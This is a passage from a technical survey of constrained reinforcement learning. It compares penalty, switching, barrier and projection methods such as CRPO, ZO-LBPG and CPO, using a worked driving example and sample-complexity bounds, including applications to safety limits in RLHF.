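Any positive p gives the blend more reward than π*. The blend also stays within the limit as long as

p ≤ (d − J_C(π*)) / (J_C(π_r) − J_C(π*)).

The right-hand side is positive because π* has margin left. Some feasible blend therefore beats π*, which contradicts the assumption that π* was optimal.

A single policy can produce any such blend by picking each action in a given state in proportion to the share of time the blend spends taking that action there.

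Policies A and B from the previous section show the effect. B alone leaves a margin of 1. The formula allows A's share to be at most one third. A share of exactly one third uses up the margin and gives the best mixture found in that section.

The same reasoning applies to RLHF. The KL penalty makes the objective concave in the response probabilities instead of linear, so a blend of two policies scores at least the weighted average of their scores, which is enough for the proof. An exactly optimized language model therefore also ends at its limit, unless the unconstrained optimum already satisfies that limit.

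### What changes for a neural network

Mixing the parameters of two networks does not produce a mixture of their occupancy measures, and a given network may be unable to represent that mixture. If a network can represent A and B but no mixture of them, its best feasible policy is B, which leaves the whole margin unused.

The theorem carries over to neural networks if we also assume that the best feasible network achieves as much reward as the best feasible policy of any kind. Every globally optimal choice of parameters then lies at the limit, but training can still stop at a local optimum short of it.

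Leftover margin is not always worth anything. Write g_r and g_c for the gradients of reward and cost with respect to the parameters. Using up a small amount m of margin, by moving along the cost gradient, changes the reward by about

m · (g_r·g_c)/‖g_c‖².

The change increases the reward only if the two gradients point in broadly the same direction. In the driving example, the ratio at x = 0.5 is 0.95, so using 0.25 of the margin should add about 0.24 to the reward. The actual gain is 0.23.

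### Linear, quadratic and exact penalties

If the best policy lies at the limit, the optimum under a good penalty should be there too. In the driving example, the reward is x − 0.05x², the cost is x and the limit is 1. The table shows where the optimum falls under three kinds of penalty. A negative x means backing away from the goal.

| Penalty subtracted from the reward | Weight | Best setting x (equal to the cost) | Reward |
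|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: weight × x | 0.5 | 5 | 3.75 |
| Linear | 0.9 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Linear | 1.2 | −2 | −2.2 |
| Quadratic: weight × (violation)² | 5 | 1.09 | 1.03 |
| Quadratic | 50 | 1.01 | 0.96 |
| Exact: weight × violation | 0.5 | 5 | 3.75 |
| Exact | 1.2 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Exact | 3 | 1 | 0.95 |

A linear penalty works only when its weight equals the correct multiplier, 0.9, and the first section showed how sensitive it is to small errors in that weight.

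A quadratic penalty applies only when the cost exceeds the limit, and the result is much less sensitive to the penalty's weight. But training always settles slightly above the limit. At the limit, the reward still rises at a rate of 0.9 while the slope of the squared violation is zero, so the cost has to exceed the limit before the penalty is steep enough to cancel the gain. With weight c, the violation is 0.9/(0.1 + 2c). Increasing the weight tenfold reduces the violation about tenfold but never removes it.

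An exact penalty rises linearly from the limit, so it has its full slope as soon as a violation begins. In the example, any weight of 0.9 or more puts the optimum at x = 1. The threshold is the correct multiplier λ*, and this holds for any problem with a zero duality gap. For a weight w of at least λ*, every policy satisfies

J_R − w·max(0, J_C − d) ≤ J_R − λ*(J_C − d).

The right-hand side is the Lagrangian at λ*, which never exceeds the best feasible reward. The constrained optimum achieves that reward with no penalty, so no policy can score higher. If w > λ*, every infeasible policy scores strictly lower.

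The developer no longer has to find λ* exactly and can use any weight above it. This makes a fixed weight practical, and *Certifiable Safe RLHF* uses one to train language models. However, the penalty has to apply to the average cost. With A and B, a weight above 2 on the average violation makes the mixture with one third A the only optimum. If each episode were penalized for its own violation instead, the score would again be linear in the share of A, and the best policy would jump between all A and all B.

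### Chattering

An exact penalty has the correct optimum, but gradient training with a fixed step size does not come to rest there. With a penalty weight of 3 and a step size of 0.1, the slope just below the limit is 0.9, so a step moves x up by about 0.09. Just above the limit, the slope is 0.9 − 3 = −2.1, so a step moves x down by about 0.21. The slope jumps from one value to the other at x = 1, so the steps do not shrink as x approaches the limit.

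A run that starts at 0.95 continues with 1.04, 0.83, 0.92, 1.01, 0.80, 0.89, 0.99, 1.08 and 0.86. It stays in a band from about 0.79 to 1.09. The width of the band, 0.3, is the step size times the weight.

Three of these ten settings exceed the limit, so the penalty applies 30% of the time. Its average weight is 0.3 × 3 = 0.9, the correct multiplier. The rule produces this average by switching between a weight of 0, which is too low, and a weight of 3, which is too high.

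Raising the penalty weight does not reduce the violations. The steps that carry x over the limit start below it, where there is no penalty, so the overshoot stays at 0.09. A weight of 30 only makes the corrections larger, and a single step can then move x from just above 1 to about −1.9. An excessive weight makes the policies during training much worse without changing the optimum.

This jitter is called "chattering", a term from control theory. In the strict sense used in *Chattering Phenomena in Time-Optimal Control for High-Order Chain-of-Integrator Systems* (2024), a control chatters when it jumps infinitely many times in a finite period. A training run has finitely many updates, so it cannot chatter in that sense. Papers on safe reinforcement learning use the word loosely, and often call the jitter "oscillation".

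This jitter and the earlier oscillation need different remedies. Extra damping of the multiplier cannot help here, since this rule has no multiplier. The two also differ in speed. With the same step size of 0.1, a full swing in the earlier run with α = 0.04 would take about 320 steps, whereas here x rises above the limit about every third step.

### Smaller steps and smoother penalties

Reducing the step size to 0.01 narrows the band from 0.3 to 0.03 but slows the rest of training. Starting from x = 10, training takes 36 steps to reach the limit with the larger step size and 357 with the smaller one. Developers can start with large steps and shrink them over time, but they have to decide how quickly.

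Developers who can accept jitter but not violations can train against a stricter limit. With a training limit of 0.9, the band in the example lies entirely below 1, but the average reward falls to about 0.80, below the attainable 0.95.

Smoothing removes the abrupt change. Control engineers do this in sliding mode control, where a controller pushes a system towards a chosen surface and reverses its push when the system crosses it. *A Nearly Optimal Chattering Reduction Method of Sliding Mode Control* (2021) replaces the abrupt reversal with a saturation function, which changes gradually near the surface.

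In the driving example, let the penalty's slope rise gradually from 0 to 3 according to 3/(1 + exp(−k(x − 1))), where k sets how sharp the change is. With k = 10 and a step size of 0.1, training converges to x = 0.92 without jitter. It stops short of the limit because the penalty's slope is already about 0.9 at that point. A larger k brings the resting point closer to 1, but when k is above about 31, the change is too sharp for the step size and the jitter returns.

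### Switching between reward and cost

Some methods drop the penalty and follow one gradient at a time. *CRPO* (constraint-rectified policy optimization; Xu, Liang and Lan, 2020) estimates the cost before each update. If the estimate is at most d + η, where η is a small tolerance, the update raises the reward. Otherwise, it lowers the cost. With several constraints, it picks any one that the policy violates and lowers that constraint's cost.

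The method needs no multiplier, penalty weight or feasible starting policy. It also avoids the lag of a learned multiplier, because it returns to optimizing the reward as soon as the estimated cost is back within the tolerance.

But CRPO also changes direction abruptly. In the driving example, with no tolerance and a step size of 0.1, reward updates move x up by about 0.09 and cost updates move it down by 0.1. The cost jitters between about 0.9 and 1.09. The movements balance when about 47% of updates are cost updates. This share equals λ*/(1 + λ*), so it plays the role of the multiplier.

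*Optimization via First-Order Switching Methods* (Upadhyay, Moon and Hashemi, 2025) uses the same share to compare switching with stochastic gradient descent, which follows a randomly sampled gradient. It also shows that switching approximates gradient descent on an exact penalty with a large weight.

The jitter slows convergence. For smooth convex problems without constraints, gradient descent needs on the order of 1/ε steps to come within ε of the optimum. Upadhyay and colleagues prove a bound of order 1/ε² for switching, and they argue that smoothness cannot improve it because the switch is not smooth. At that rate, halving the error takes four times as many steps instead of twice as many.

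Upadhyay and colleagues replace the hard switch with a weighted average of the two gradients, whose weight on cost rises smoothly near the limit. This can still cause difficulty when there are several parameters, because the combined update has a rotational component unless the reward and cost gradients are parallel. The rotation is like the circling in the bilinear problem, and a sharper switch makes it stronger. They therefore combine soft switching with the optimistic updates described earlier.

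For policies stored in a table, Xu and colleagues prove that CRPO's shortfall in reward and its constraint violation both shrink in proportion to 1/√T over T updates. This guarantee applies to a policy drawn at random from those that passed the cost check, not to the last iterate. For two-layer networks, the bound has an additional error that shrinks only as m^(−1/8), where m is the network's width, so halving that error would take a network 256 times as wide.

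The evidence on where CRPO settles is mixed. Xu and colleagues tested it on two simulated control tasks, balancing a pole and swinging up a two-link arm. CRPO's costs followed the limits almost exactly, while a tuned primal-dual method tended to enforce them too strongly or too weakly. The reported curves average ten runs, which can hide jitter in individual runs. In a comparison on a single simulated navigation task, *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* found that CRPO settled well inside the limit and gave up reward.

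### Soft switching with a buffer zone

Gu, Sel and colleagues (*Balance Reward and Safety Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, 2024) trace CRPO's oscillation near the limit to conflict between the reward and cost gradients. An update for reward undoes part of the last update for cost, and vice versa. Their method, PCRPO, places a buffer zone around the limit. When the cost is above the zone, PCRPO works only on lowering it. When the cost is below the zone, PCRPO works only on raising the reward. Inside the zone, it works on both.

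PCRPO combines the reward gradient and the direction that lowers cost according to the angle between them. If the angle is at most 90 degrees, PCRPO averages the two. If the angle is larger, it first removes from each direction the part that opposes the other.

Suppose raising either of two parameters increases the reward equally, but only the first increases the cost. The reward gradient is (1, 1) and the direction that lowers cost is (−1, 0). After the removal, the two vectors become (0, 1) and (−0.5, 0.5), which average to (−0.25, 0.75). A small step in that direction raises the reward and lowers the cost.

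The driving example has only one parameter, so the two directions are exactly opposed and nothing is left after the removal. The policy therefore stops inside the zone. With a zone from 0.85 to 1, a run that starts at x = 0 stops at 0.86. It doesn't jitter, but the reward is 0.83 instead of 0.95, and the stopping point depends on where the run entered the zone.

With more parameters, updates inside the zone can keep lowering the cost until the policy leaves through the lower edge. Reward updates then push it back in, so some switching can continue at that edge. Gu, Sel and colleagues also shrank the zone during training. On a simulated walking robot, the cost then converged to the limit while the reward stayed high.

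A follow-up method, ESPO, keeps the buffer zone and varies the number of samples. *Enhancing Efficiency of Safe Reinforcement Learning via Sample Manipulation* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2024) proves, for policies stored in a table, that a policy that falls below the zone's upper edge stays below it if the weights on the two gradients are suitably chosen. Because the upper edge can lie above the limit, this does not rule out violations.

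They also counted 500 updates on a task in which a simulated humanoid learns to stand up:

| Method | Reward only | Reward and cost | Cost only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRPO | 178 | – | 322 |
| ESPO | 298 | 199 | 3 |

ESPO made far fewer cost-only updates, but its rule was also more lenient. The cost limit was 1,400, but the initial settings put the upper edge of the buffer at 1,700. The counts therefore reflect the wider tolerance as well as the smoother switching.

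### Noisy cost estimates and false switches

The analysis so far assumes that the training rule uses the true cost. In practice, it uses an average over a limited number of episodes. Suppose the cost of a single episode has a standard deviation of 2 and each estimate averages 100 episodes. The standard error is then 0.2. If the errors are normally distributed, a policy with a true cost of 0.9 appears to exceed the limit of 1 in about 31% of estimates, and a policy with a true cost of 1.1 appears to be within the limit equally often. Reducing these error rates to about 2% takes 16 times as many episodes.

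Noise affects training most at the limit, which is where the best policy lies according to the theorem. A policy exactly at the limit appears unsafe in half of its measurements, and a hard switch responds to each measurement as if it had no error.

Noise also changes where an exact penalty settles. With small steps, the run hovers where the penalty applies just often enough to cancel the gain in reward. With a weight of 3, the penalty must apply on about 30% of updates, which happens at x = 0.90. With a weight of 1, it must apply on about 88%, which happens only at x = 1.23. Without noise, the optimum would be exactly 1 for both weights. A weight only slightly above the threshold is therefore unsafe when the estimates are noisy.

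Having many constraints makes the problem worse. *First-Order Softmax Weighted Switching Gradient Method for Distributed Stochastic Minimax Optimization* (Luo, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2026) studies federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model without pooling their data. Each device has its own limit, and a simple switching rule corrects whichever device appears worst. If several are nearly tied, noise keeps changing which one appears worst, so the updates keep changing direction.

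Luo and colleagues spread the correction over all devices, with weights proportional to exp(αg_i), where g_i is the estimated violation on device i. With α = 10 and violations of 0.02 and 0, the weights are 55% and 45%. If noise swaps the two estimates, the weights shift by ten percentage points instead of moving entirely from one device to the other. The weighted average violation is 0.011, which understates the worst device's 0.02, so the method also uses a stricter tolerance. The number of samples it needs grows roughly as 1/ε⁴, where ε is the error, so halving the error takes about 16 times as many samples.

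ESPO adjusts its sample size according to whether the gradients conflict. In two robot tasks, Gu, Shi and colleagues initially collected 10% more samples than the default when they did and 40% fewer when they did not. Noise can also bias the buffer-zone update, because the same samples determine both the gradients and how the method combines them. Gu, Sel and colleagues therefore require the noise in the gradient estimates to shrink towards zero.

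False switches can occur even without random noise, when every probability is computed exactly. Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki (2022), in *Recursive Constraints to Prevent Instability in Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give a small example in which an agent repeatedly chooses to go left or right. Going left ends the episode sooner but is riskier, and the limit on the probability of failure is 85%. An agent that always goes left fails 88.6% of the time, so the learning algorithm switches to going right. It then evaluates a single move to the left followed by moves to the right. That plan fails only 82.4% of the time, so going left looks safe again and the algorithm switches back, repeating the cycle forever.

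Choosing policies by noisy cost estimates adds another bias. CRPO picks its final policy from those that passed the cost check, and some passed only because their estimates were too low. Xu and colleagues account for this by adding the estimation error to the tolerance in their bound on the violation. A developer can correct for sampling luck by measuring the cost again on fresh episodes before release, but this doesn't correct for errors in a learned cost model, which training near the limit can exploit.

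## Theory: what barrier and projection methods guarantee, and at what price

Learned multipliers and exact penalties correct a violation after it has begun. A log barrier acts earlier, as the policy approaches the limit, and a projection method builds the limit into every update. Some versions of these methods provably bound violations during training or rule them out. The strictest guarantees require a very large number of samples and advance knowledge of how sharply the cost can change.

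### The log barrier as an automatic multiplier

The log-barrier objective adds the logarithm of the margin to the reward:

J_R(π) + η·log(d − J_C(π)).

Here η is a small positive weight (the μ of the first section). The gradient with respect to the policy's parameters is

∇J_R − [η/(d − J_C)]·∇J_C.

The Lagrangian has the gradient ∇J_R − λ∇J_C, so the barrier acts like a penalty whose multiplier is

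λ = η/(d − J_C) = η/margin.

With η = 0.01, this implied multiplier rises from 0.02 at a margin of 0.5 to 1 at a margin of 0.01 and 10 at a margin of 0.001. Boyd and Vandenberghe compare the barrier to a force field that repels the solution from the limit.

The implied multiplier depends only on the current margin and has no memory of past violations. In the driving example, with reward x − 0.05x², cost x and a limit of 1, training in continuous time follows

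ẋ = 1 − 0.1x − η/(1 − x).

This equation has no inertia, so x moves to its resting point without oscillating. If there are several limits, each has its own log term and implied multiplier.

### How close the barrier optimum comes to the limit

The barrier's optimum always lies some distance inside the constraint boundary. As η shrinks, it approaches the constrained optimum along a curve called the central path. The table shows this path for the driving example, where the constrained optimum is x = 1 with a multiplier of 0.9.

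| Barrier weight η | Best setting x | Implied multiplier | Shortfall in reward | Curvature at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.890 | 0.911 | 0.099 | 8.4 |
| 0.01 | 0.989 | 0.901 | 0.010 | 81 |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.900 | 0.001 | 810 |

The shortfall is almost exactly η. For convex problems, Boyd and Vandenberghe prove that it is never more than η per constraint. To see why, let π_η be the barrier optimum and λ_η its implied multiplier. The barrier gradient is zero at π_η, so the gradient of the Lagrangian with multiplier λ_η is zero there too. In a convex problem, this means that π_η maximizes that Lagrangian, so

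g(λ_η) = J_R(π_η) + λ_η·margin = J_R(π_η) + η.

As the first section showed, g(λ) is never below the best feasible reward, so the reward of π_η is at most η below the best feasible reward. The same calculation shows that the barrier relaxes complementary slackness, since the product of multiplier and margin equals η instead of zero.

The argument fails for neural networks because a zero gradient no longer implies a maximum. *IPO* (Liu, Ding and Liu, 2019) states the same bound for interior-point policy optimization, which adds a log barrier to a standard policy-gradient method. The proof infers a maximum from a zero gradient without assuming convexity, so for networks the bound is only a guide. In RLHF, the KL penalty makes the problem concave in the response probabilities, so the bound holds for the best distribution of responses, though training may not reach it.

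### A sharper barrier is harder to optimize

A smaller η loses less reward but makes the objective curve more sharply near the limit. The barrier adds a term of size η/margin² to the objective's second derivative along the cost gradient. At the optimum, the margin is about η/λ*, so this term is about λ*²/η. Reducing η tenfold therefore makes the curvature about ten times as large, as in the last column of the table.

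Gradient ascent is stable near an optimum only if the step size is below 2 divided by the curvature. In the driving example, this limit falls from about 0.24 at η = 0.1 to about 0.025 at η = 0.01.

The barrier is steep only in the direction that crosses the limit, so it causes the same ill-conditioning as a large augmented-Lagrangian weight and slows progress along the limit. Suppose the driving policy has a second setting that does not affect the cost and has a curvature of 0.1. With a step size of one over the largest curvature, cutting that setting's error tenfold takes about 190 steps at η = 0.1 and about 1,900 at η = 0.01.

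Classical interior-point methods avoid most of this slowdown by using Newton's method, which rescales each step by the curvature. They solve the problem with a large η, then repeatedly reduce η by a factor of perhaps 10 or 20 and solve again from the previous solution. Boyd and Vandenberghe report that the total number of Newton steps is typically in the tens. For a large network, the matrix of second derivatives is too big to compute, so training usually relies on gradients alone. Liu and colleagues observed the resulting trade-off in experiments where a sharper barrier could bring a higher reward but converged more slowly. They suggest a binary search for the weight.

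### Why a barrier alone does not keep training safe

The log barrier becomes infinitely steep at the limit, but a finite step can jump over the steep part. With η = 0.01, a step size of 0.1 and x = 0.95, the margin is 0.05 and the implied multiplier is 0.2, so the slope of the objective is 0.705. The next step takes x to 1.02, beyond the limit, where the logarithm is undefined.

If the training code keeps using the gradient formula there, the violation gets worse. The margin and the implied multiplier are now both negative, so the barrier term rewards a higher cost, and the next step takes x to 1.16. A very small margin causes a different problem. At x = 0.999 the implied multiplier is 10, and one step moves the policy back to x = 0.09, where it earns very little reward.

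Zeng and Zhang (2018) overlook this problem in *A Logarithmic Barrier Method For Proximal Policy Optimization*. They use a barrier to limit how far each update changes the policy, and they state that it keeps every update within the allowed region. But they train with ordinary stochastic gradient steps, and the barrier does not prevent such a step from landing outside the region, even though the optimum lies inside it. IPO also uses an ordinary learning rate, but it can stay feasible if the rate is low enough. Ni and Kamgarpour (2025) achieved this in a grid-world test in *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes* by tuning the step size by hand.

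### A step that uses at most half the margin

Usmanova, As and colleagues (2022), in *Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization with Application to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, choose the step size from the current margin. Their method is called LB-SGD, for log-barrier stochastic gradient descent. Let a be the margin, b the rate at which the cost changes along the update direction, and M an upper bound on the curvature of the cost. Moving the parameters a distance s raises the cost by at most

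|b|s + Ms²/2.

LB-SGD limits the distance to

s ≤ a/(2|b| + √(aM)).

This uses at most half the margin. Let p be the share of the denominator that comes from 2|b|. At the largest allowed distance, the linear term uses pa/2 and the quadratic term uses (1 − p)²a/2, which is at most (1 − p)a/2. The total is therefore at most a/2.

A second rule keeps the step size below the reciprocal of an upper bound on the barrier's local curvature, which ensures that the step improves the barrier objective. In the driving example, this bound is 0.1 + 8η/a². With η = 0.01, a run that starts at 0.95 now moves to 0.972, 0.977, 0.980 and 0.982, approaching the barrier's optimum of 0.989 from below.

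The half-margin rule alone would not keep the policy at a useful distance from the limit, because ten steps that each use half the remaining margin would leave less than 0.1% of the original margin. The proofs must also show that the barrier moves the policy away from the limit before the margin becomes too small, which requires a further assumption, described below.

Usmanova and colleagues prove that, for general non-convex problems, LB-SGD approaches a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for a constrained optimum. Ni and Kamgarpour apply LB-SGD to constrained Markov decision processes. They prove that, under additional assumptions on the policy class, the last iterate comes close to the globally best policy and, with high probability, every policy along the way is feasible.

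### ZO-LBPG: a safe barrier method for human feedback

*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adapts this approach to training from human judgments. Its method, zeroth-order log-barrier policy gradient (ZO-LBPG), has no reward model or cost model. "Zeroth-order" means it estimates gradients by slightly changing the policy and observing the outcome. People also see responses from the changed policies, so Chen and colleagues require those policies to be feasible too.

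Each iteration has four steps:

1. The current policy generates a batch of responses, and several evaluators judge whether each one is acceptable. An assumed formula converts the share of positive answers into a margin for that response. Under the Bradley–Terry model, 73% positive answers correspond to a margin of 1. The method averages these values and subtracts an allowance for error, which gives a lower bound on the policy's margin.
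2. The method moves the parameters a small distance in a random direction and generates a second response to the same prompt. Evaluators compare the two responses for helpfulness and for harmlessness. After many such comparisons, the method weights each direction by the difference it made and averages the results to estimate the gradients.
3. From the harmlessness gradient, the method calculates how fast the margin would change along the planned update. It adds an allowance for error, which gives an upper bound on that rate.
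4. The method puts both bounds into the half-margin rule and takes the step.

Two details of the second step make the gradient estimates reliable enough. First, both responses in a pair use the same random numbers. Because the two policies are nearly identical, they then usually produce the same text, so the difference between their scores varies much less than it would for independent responses. Second, each pair has its own random direction. Earlier methods used a single direction for all pairs in an iteration. Their estimates are correct on average, but any one can be far from the true gradient, and the safety of each update depends on its own estimate.

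The main safety theorem covers a run of T iterations in which each set of estimates falls outside its error bounds with probability at most p. With probability at least 1 − Tp, every policy in the run keeps a margin of at least cη, and every slightly changed policy keeps at least half of that. The proof uses the half-margin rule, the fact that each step raises the barrier objective, and the fact that the repulsion stops the product of the small margins from shrinking once the smallest margin falls below a certain multiple of η.

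The constant c can be very small. For n constraints, it is

c = 1.5·(ℓ/(18nL))ⁿ,

where L is the fastest rate at which any margin can change, and ℓ is a rate at which training can improve all the nearly active constraints together. In the best case, ℓ = L, c is about 0.08 for one constraint and about 0.00001 for three. With η = 0.01, three constraints leave a guaranteed margin of about 10⁻⁷. The theorem therefore rules out violations, with high probability, but it promises hardly any room for a mistake in its assumptions.

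### Why errors in the margin hurt most

The margin appears in the denominator of the implied multiplier, so small errors in it have large effects. At the optimum for η = 0.01, the true margin is 0.0111 and the implied multiplier is 0.90. An estimate that is 0.005 too high lowers the multiplier to 0.62, and one that is 0.005 too low raises it to 1.64.

If the two errors are equally likely, the margin estimate is correct on average, but the average multiplier is 1.13, about 25% too high. Usmanova and colleagues point out that a ratio of two noisy quantities can also produce extreme values, which makes LB-SGD very sensitive to noise in the measured cost.

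Chen and colleagues compare this sensitivity with the effect of errors in the gradients. The barrier multiplies an error in the cost gradient by about η/margin, which is 0.9 in the example, and an error in the margin by about η/margin², which is 81. Near the limit, the gradients must be accurate to order η, but the margin must be accurate to order η². The error of an average falls only with the square root of the number of samples, so estimating the margin this accurately takes on the order of 1/η⁴ responses per iteration, and halving η multiplies that number by 16.

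Even moderate accuracy can require many episodes. If the cost of a single episode has a standard deviation of 2, as in the earlier example, reducing the standard error to 0.005 takes 160,000 episodes per update.

ZO-LBPG uses a lower bound on the margin because overestimating the margin can let the policy cross the limit, whereas underestimating it makes the policy overcautious. This caution gives up some reward. In the driving example, an allowance of 0.005 moves the resting point from 0.989 to about 0.984.

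### What the guarantees assume

The first requirement is a starting policy with a known positive margin. For convex problems, Boyd and Vandenberghe describe a first phase that looks for such a point by minimizing the largest violation. If the starting policy is unsafe, this phase has to pass through other unsafe policies, so training cannot be safe throughout. Relaxed barriers, which stay finite beyond the limit, allow an unsafe start but cannot rule out violations.

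The developer also must know an upper bound on the curvature of the cost. Chen and colleagues derive one from bounds on how quickly the policy's log-probabilities change with its parameters. Their formula contains the factor 1/(1 − γ)², which is 10,000 for a discount factor of 0.99. For a large neural network, the other quantities in the formula are hard to bound tightly. The half-margin rule no longer guarantees safety if the assumed bound is too low, and the steps are smaller than necessary if it is too high.

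The argument that the policy turns back from the limit relies on an extended form of the Mangasarian–Fromovitz constraint qualification. Whenever one or more constraints are nearly active, some direction must improve all of them at a rate of at least ℓ. This can fail if constraints conflict. Suppose one limit applies to harmful answers and another to refusals of legitimate requests. If the model cannot tell certain borderline requests apart, every change that reduces harmful answers may increase wrongful refusals, and vice versa, so that close to both limits no direction improves both. Ni and Kamgarpour construct an example without this assumption in which the margin can shrink to the order of e^(−1/η). For η = 0.01, that is less than 10⁻⁴³, far too small to measure.

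ZO-LBPG also assumes that evaluators' answers follow the formula that converts votes into margins. If evaluators are systematically more lenient than the formula implies, the calculated margin is too large, and more votes do not correct it.

Convergence to the best policy requires further assumptions. One of them, relaxed Fisher non-degeneracy, is that any direction of parameter change that affects the policy must affect it by more than some minimum amount. Ni and Kamgarpour show that this fails for common softmax policies as they become deterministic. Language models also choose tokens with a softmax. A developer can restore the condition by restricting the range of the parameters, but this also excludes some policies. The safety theorem does not depend on this condition, so training could remain safe and still end at a poor policy.

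### The price in samples

Ni and Kamgarpour's method needs on the order of 1/ε⁶ samples, ignoring logarithmic factors, to come within ε of the best reward, apart from an error due to the limits of the policy class. The best earlier policy-gradient method in their comparison needs 1/ε⁴ but only guarantees that violations average out to zero over training. Keeping every policy safe therefore multiplies the number of samples needed by 1/ε², or 100 at ε = 0.1.

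These figures are upper bounds from proofs, so they partly reflect how tight each proof is. In the same comparison, the regularized primal-dual method of Ding and colleagues, whose guarantee covers only the last iterate, has a bound of 1/ε¹⁴, far worse than the barrier method's. Ni and Kamgarpour leave open whether safe exploration requires this many samples or a better algorithm could use fewer.

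Human feedback raises the price further. With D trainable parameters, ZO-LBPG needs on the order of

1/ε⁶ + D³/ε⁵ responses and 1/ε⁸ + D⁵/ε⁷ human judgments.

Chen and colleagues emphasize that the leading terms, 1/ε⁶ and 1/ε⁸, do not depend on D. But a leading term is the larger one only when ε is extremely small. For the number of judgments, ε has to be below 1/D⁵, which is about 0.00003 for the eight parameters trained in their language-model test (described in a later section) and 10⁻⁴⁵ for a billion parameters. At ε = 0.1 and D = 8, the leading term is 100 million and the term that depends on D is about 330 billion. The formulas leave out constants, so these are not predictions, but they show that the number of parameters matters a great deal at realistic accuracies.

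The theory therefore does not yet provide an affordable way to train all the parameters of a large model using human judgments while guaranteeing safety at every step. A developer could reduce the expense by training only a few parameters, replacing people with a learned cost model, or accepting weaker guarantees. With a cost model, the guarantee would apply to the cost model's scores, not to people's judgments.

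### Constrained Policy Optimization

Instead of adding a barrier, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, solve a small constrained problem at every update. Let g_r and g_c be the gradients of reward and cost, and Δ the change in the parameters. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) solves

maximize g_r·Δ

subject to (J_C − d) + g_c·Δ ≤ 0 and ½ΔᵀHΔ ≤ δ.

The first constraint requires a linear prediction of the new cost to be within the limit. The second keeps the new policy close to the old one. The matrix H describes how quickly the KL divergence between the two policies grows, and δ is the largest divergence allowed. The policies that satisfy the second constraint form the trust region.

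The solution has the form

Δ = κH⁻¹(g_r − λg_c),

where κ sets the length of the step and λ is the multiplier for the cost. CPO calculates λ from scratch at each update, using the current gradients and margin, so the multiplier cannot lag behind the cost as a learned one does. With a single limit, there is an exact formula for the solution.

In the driving example, suppose the trust region lets x move by at most 0.1. From x = 0.95, CPO moves to exactly 1 and stays there. The exact-penalty run with a step size of 0.1 went from the same point to 1.04 and then jittered. CPO avoids the jitter because it shortens the step to fit the remaining margin.

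If the policy exceeds the limit by more than √(2δ·g_cᵀH⁻¹g_c), the largest reduction in cost that the trust region allows, no step within the region satisfies the predicted constraint. CPO then takes a recovery step, which ignores the reward and lowers the cost as much as the trust region allows. From x = 1.3, it moves to 1.2 and then to 1.1. An ordinary step from there reaches the limit.

After calculating a step, CPO checks it against estimates from the sampled data and shortens it until the estimated cost is acceptable. *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024), which limits the cost of individual states, keeps both the recovery step and this check because approximation errors can still cause violations.

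### What CPO's bound does and does not cover

CPO predicts the new policy's cost from states the old policy visited, but the new policy also visits different states. For example, a robot that drives slightly faster may enter corridors it rarely entered before. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that CPO's estimate of the reward matches the true value and gradient at the current policy but is accurate only to first order elsewhere. The same is true of the cost estimate.

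Achiam and colleagues prove a limit on the resulting error. If an update solves the trust-region problem exactly, before the straight-line approximation, the new policy satisfies

J_C ≤ d + √(2δ)·γ·ε_C/(1 − γ)².

Here ε_C is the largest change in expected future cost, over all states, when the new policy chooses one action and the old policy then continues. With δ = 0.01 and ε_C = 0.1, the bound allows a violation of about 1.3 for γ = 0.9 and about 140 for γ = 0.99. If no single step costs more than 1, the total discounted cost for γ = 0.99 can never exceed 100, so the bound rules nothing out, although actual violations may be much smaller.

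When language models are trained with one-step episodes, γ can be zero, and the bound then allows no violation, but errors from limited samples and from the linear approximation remain.

Achiam and colleagues also describe an update that guarantees every later policy is feasible if the starting policy is. It penalizes changes to the policy by subtracting one term from the reward and adding another to the predicted cost, with weights large enough to cover the worst-case error. When γ is close to 1, these penalties are so large that the policy hardly moves, so CPO uses the trust region instead. CPO can also add a safety margin to the cost, such as the predicted probability of entering an unsafe state soon.

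### Moving along the limit and across it

*Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, which proved that the best policy lies at the limit, also proposes an algorithm for reaching it. The method, BSPG, splits each update into a part along the limit and a part across it. Leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, the update direction is

[g_r − ((g_r·g_c)/‖g_c‖²)·g_c] − k(J_C − d)·g_c/‖g_c‖.

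The expression in square brackets is the reward gradient without its component in the direction of the cost gradient. To first order, moving in this direction raises the reward and leaves the cost unchanged. The last term moves the policy toward the limit, lowering the cost if the policy is infeasible and raising it if there is margin left, and k sets its strength. This term shrinks as the cost approaches the limit, so it does not cause the abrupt reversals of a hard switch.

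Collecting the terms that contain g_c shows that the update is also a Lagrangian step with the implied multiplier

λ = (g_r·g_c)/‖g_c‖² + k(J_C − d)/‖g_c‖.

Unlike a barrier's multiplier, BSPG's can be negative. A negative multiplier rewards cost, so BSPG can use up leftover margin even when reward alone would not lead it to do so.

This can be a disadvantage when the best policy does not lie at the limit. If the limit in the driving example is 12, BSPG continues past the best setting, x = 10, to x = 12. The reward falls from 5 to 4.8, and the implied multiplier is −0.2. A barrier with a small weight would settle near x = 10. BSPG therefore suits problems where the developer knows the limit is active.

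*Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* proves that under BSPG the cost converges to the constraint limit from either side. The proof assumes exact gradients, a cost gradient that never vanishes, and step sizes that shrink at a suitable rate. If the parameters also converge, then at the point they reach, no small move that keeps the cost at the limit can raise the reward to first order. These results do not cover the practical version, which uses sampled and normalized gradients and an estimated margin.

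### First-order safety leaves a second-order error

CPO's prediction and BSPG's movement along the limit both treat the cost as linear over one step, but real cost functions curve. Suppose a policy has two settings, x and y, with a cost of x² + y² and a limit of 1. The feasible policies form a disc whose edge is the limit. At (1, 0), moving in the y direction leaves the cost unchanged to first order, but a step of length s takes the policy to (1, s), where the cost is 1 + s². A step of 0.1 therefore exceeds the limit by 0.01, and a step of 0.01 exceeds it by 0.0001.

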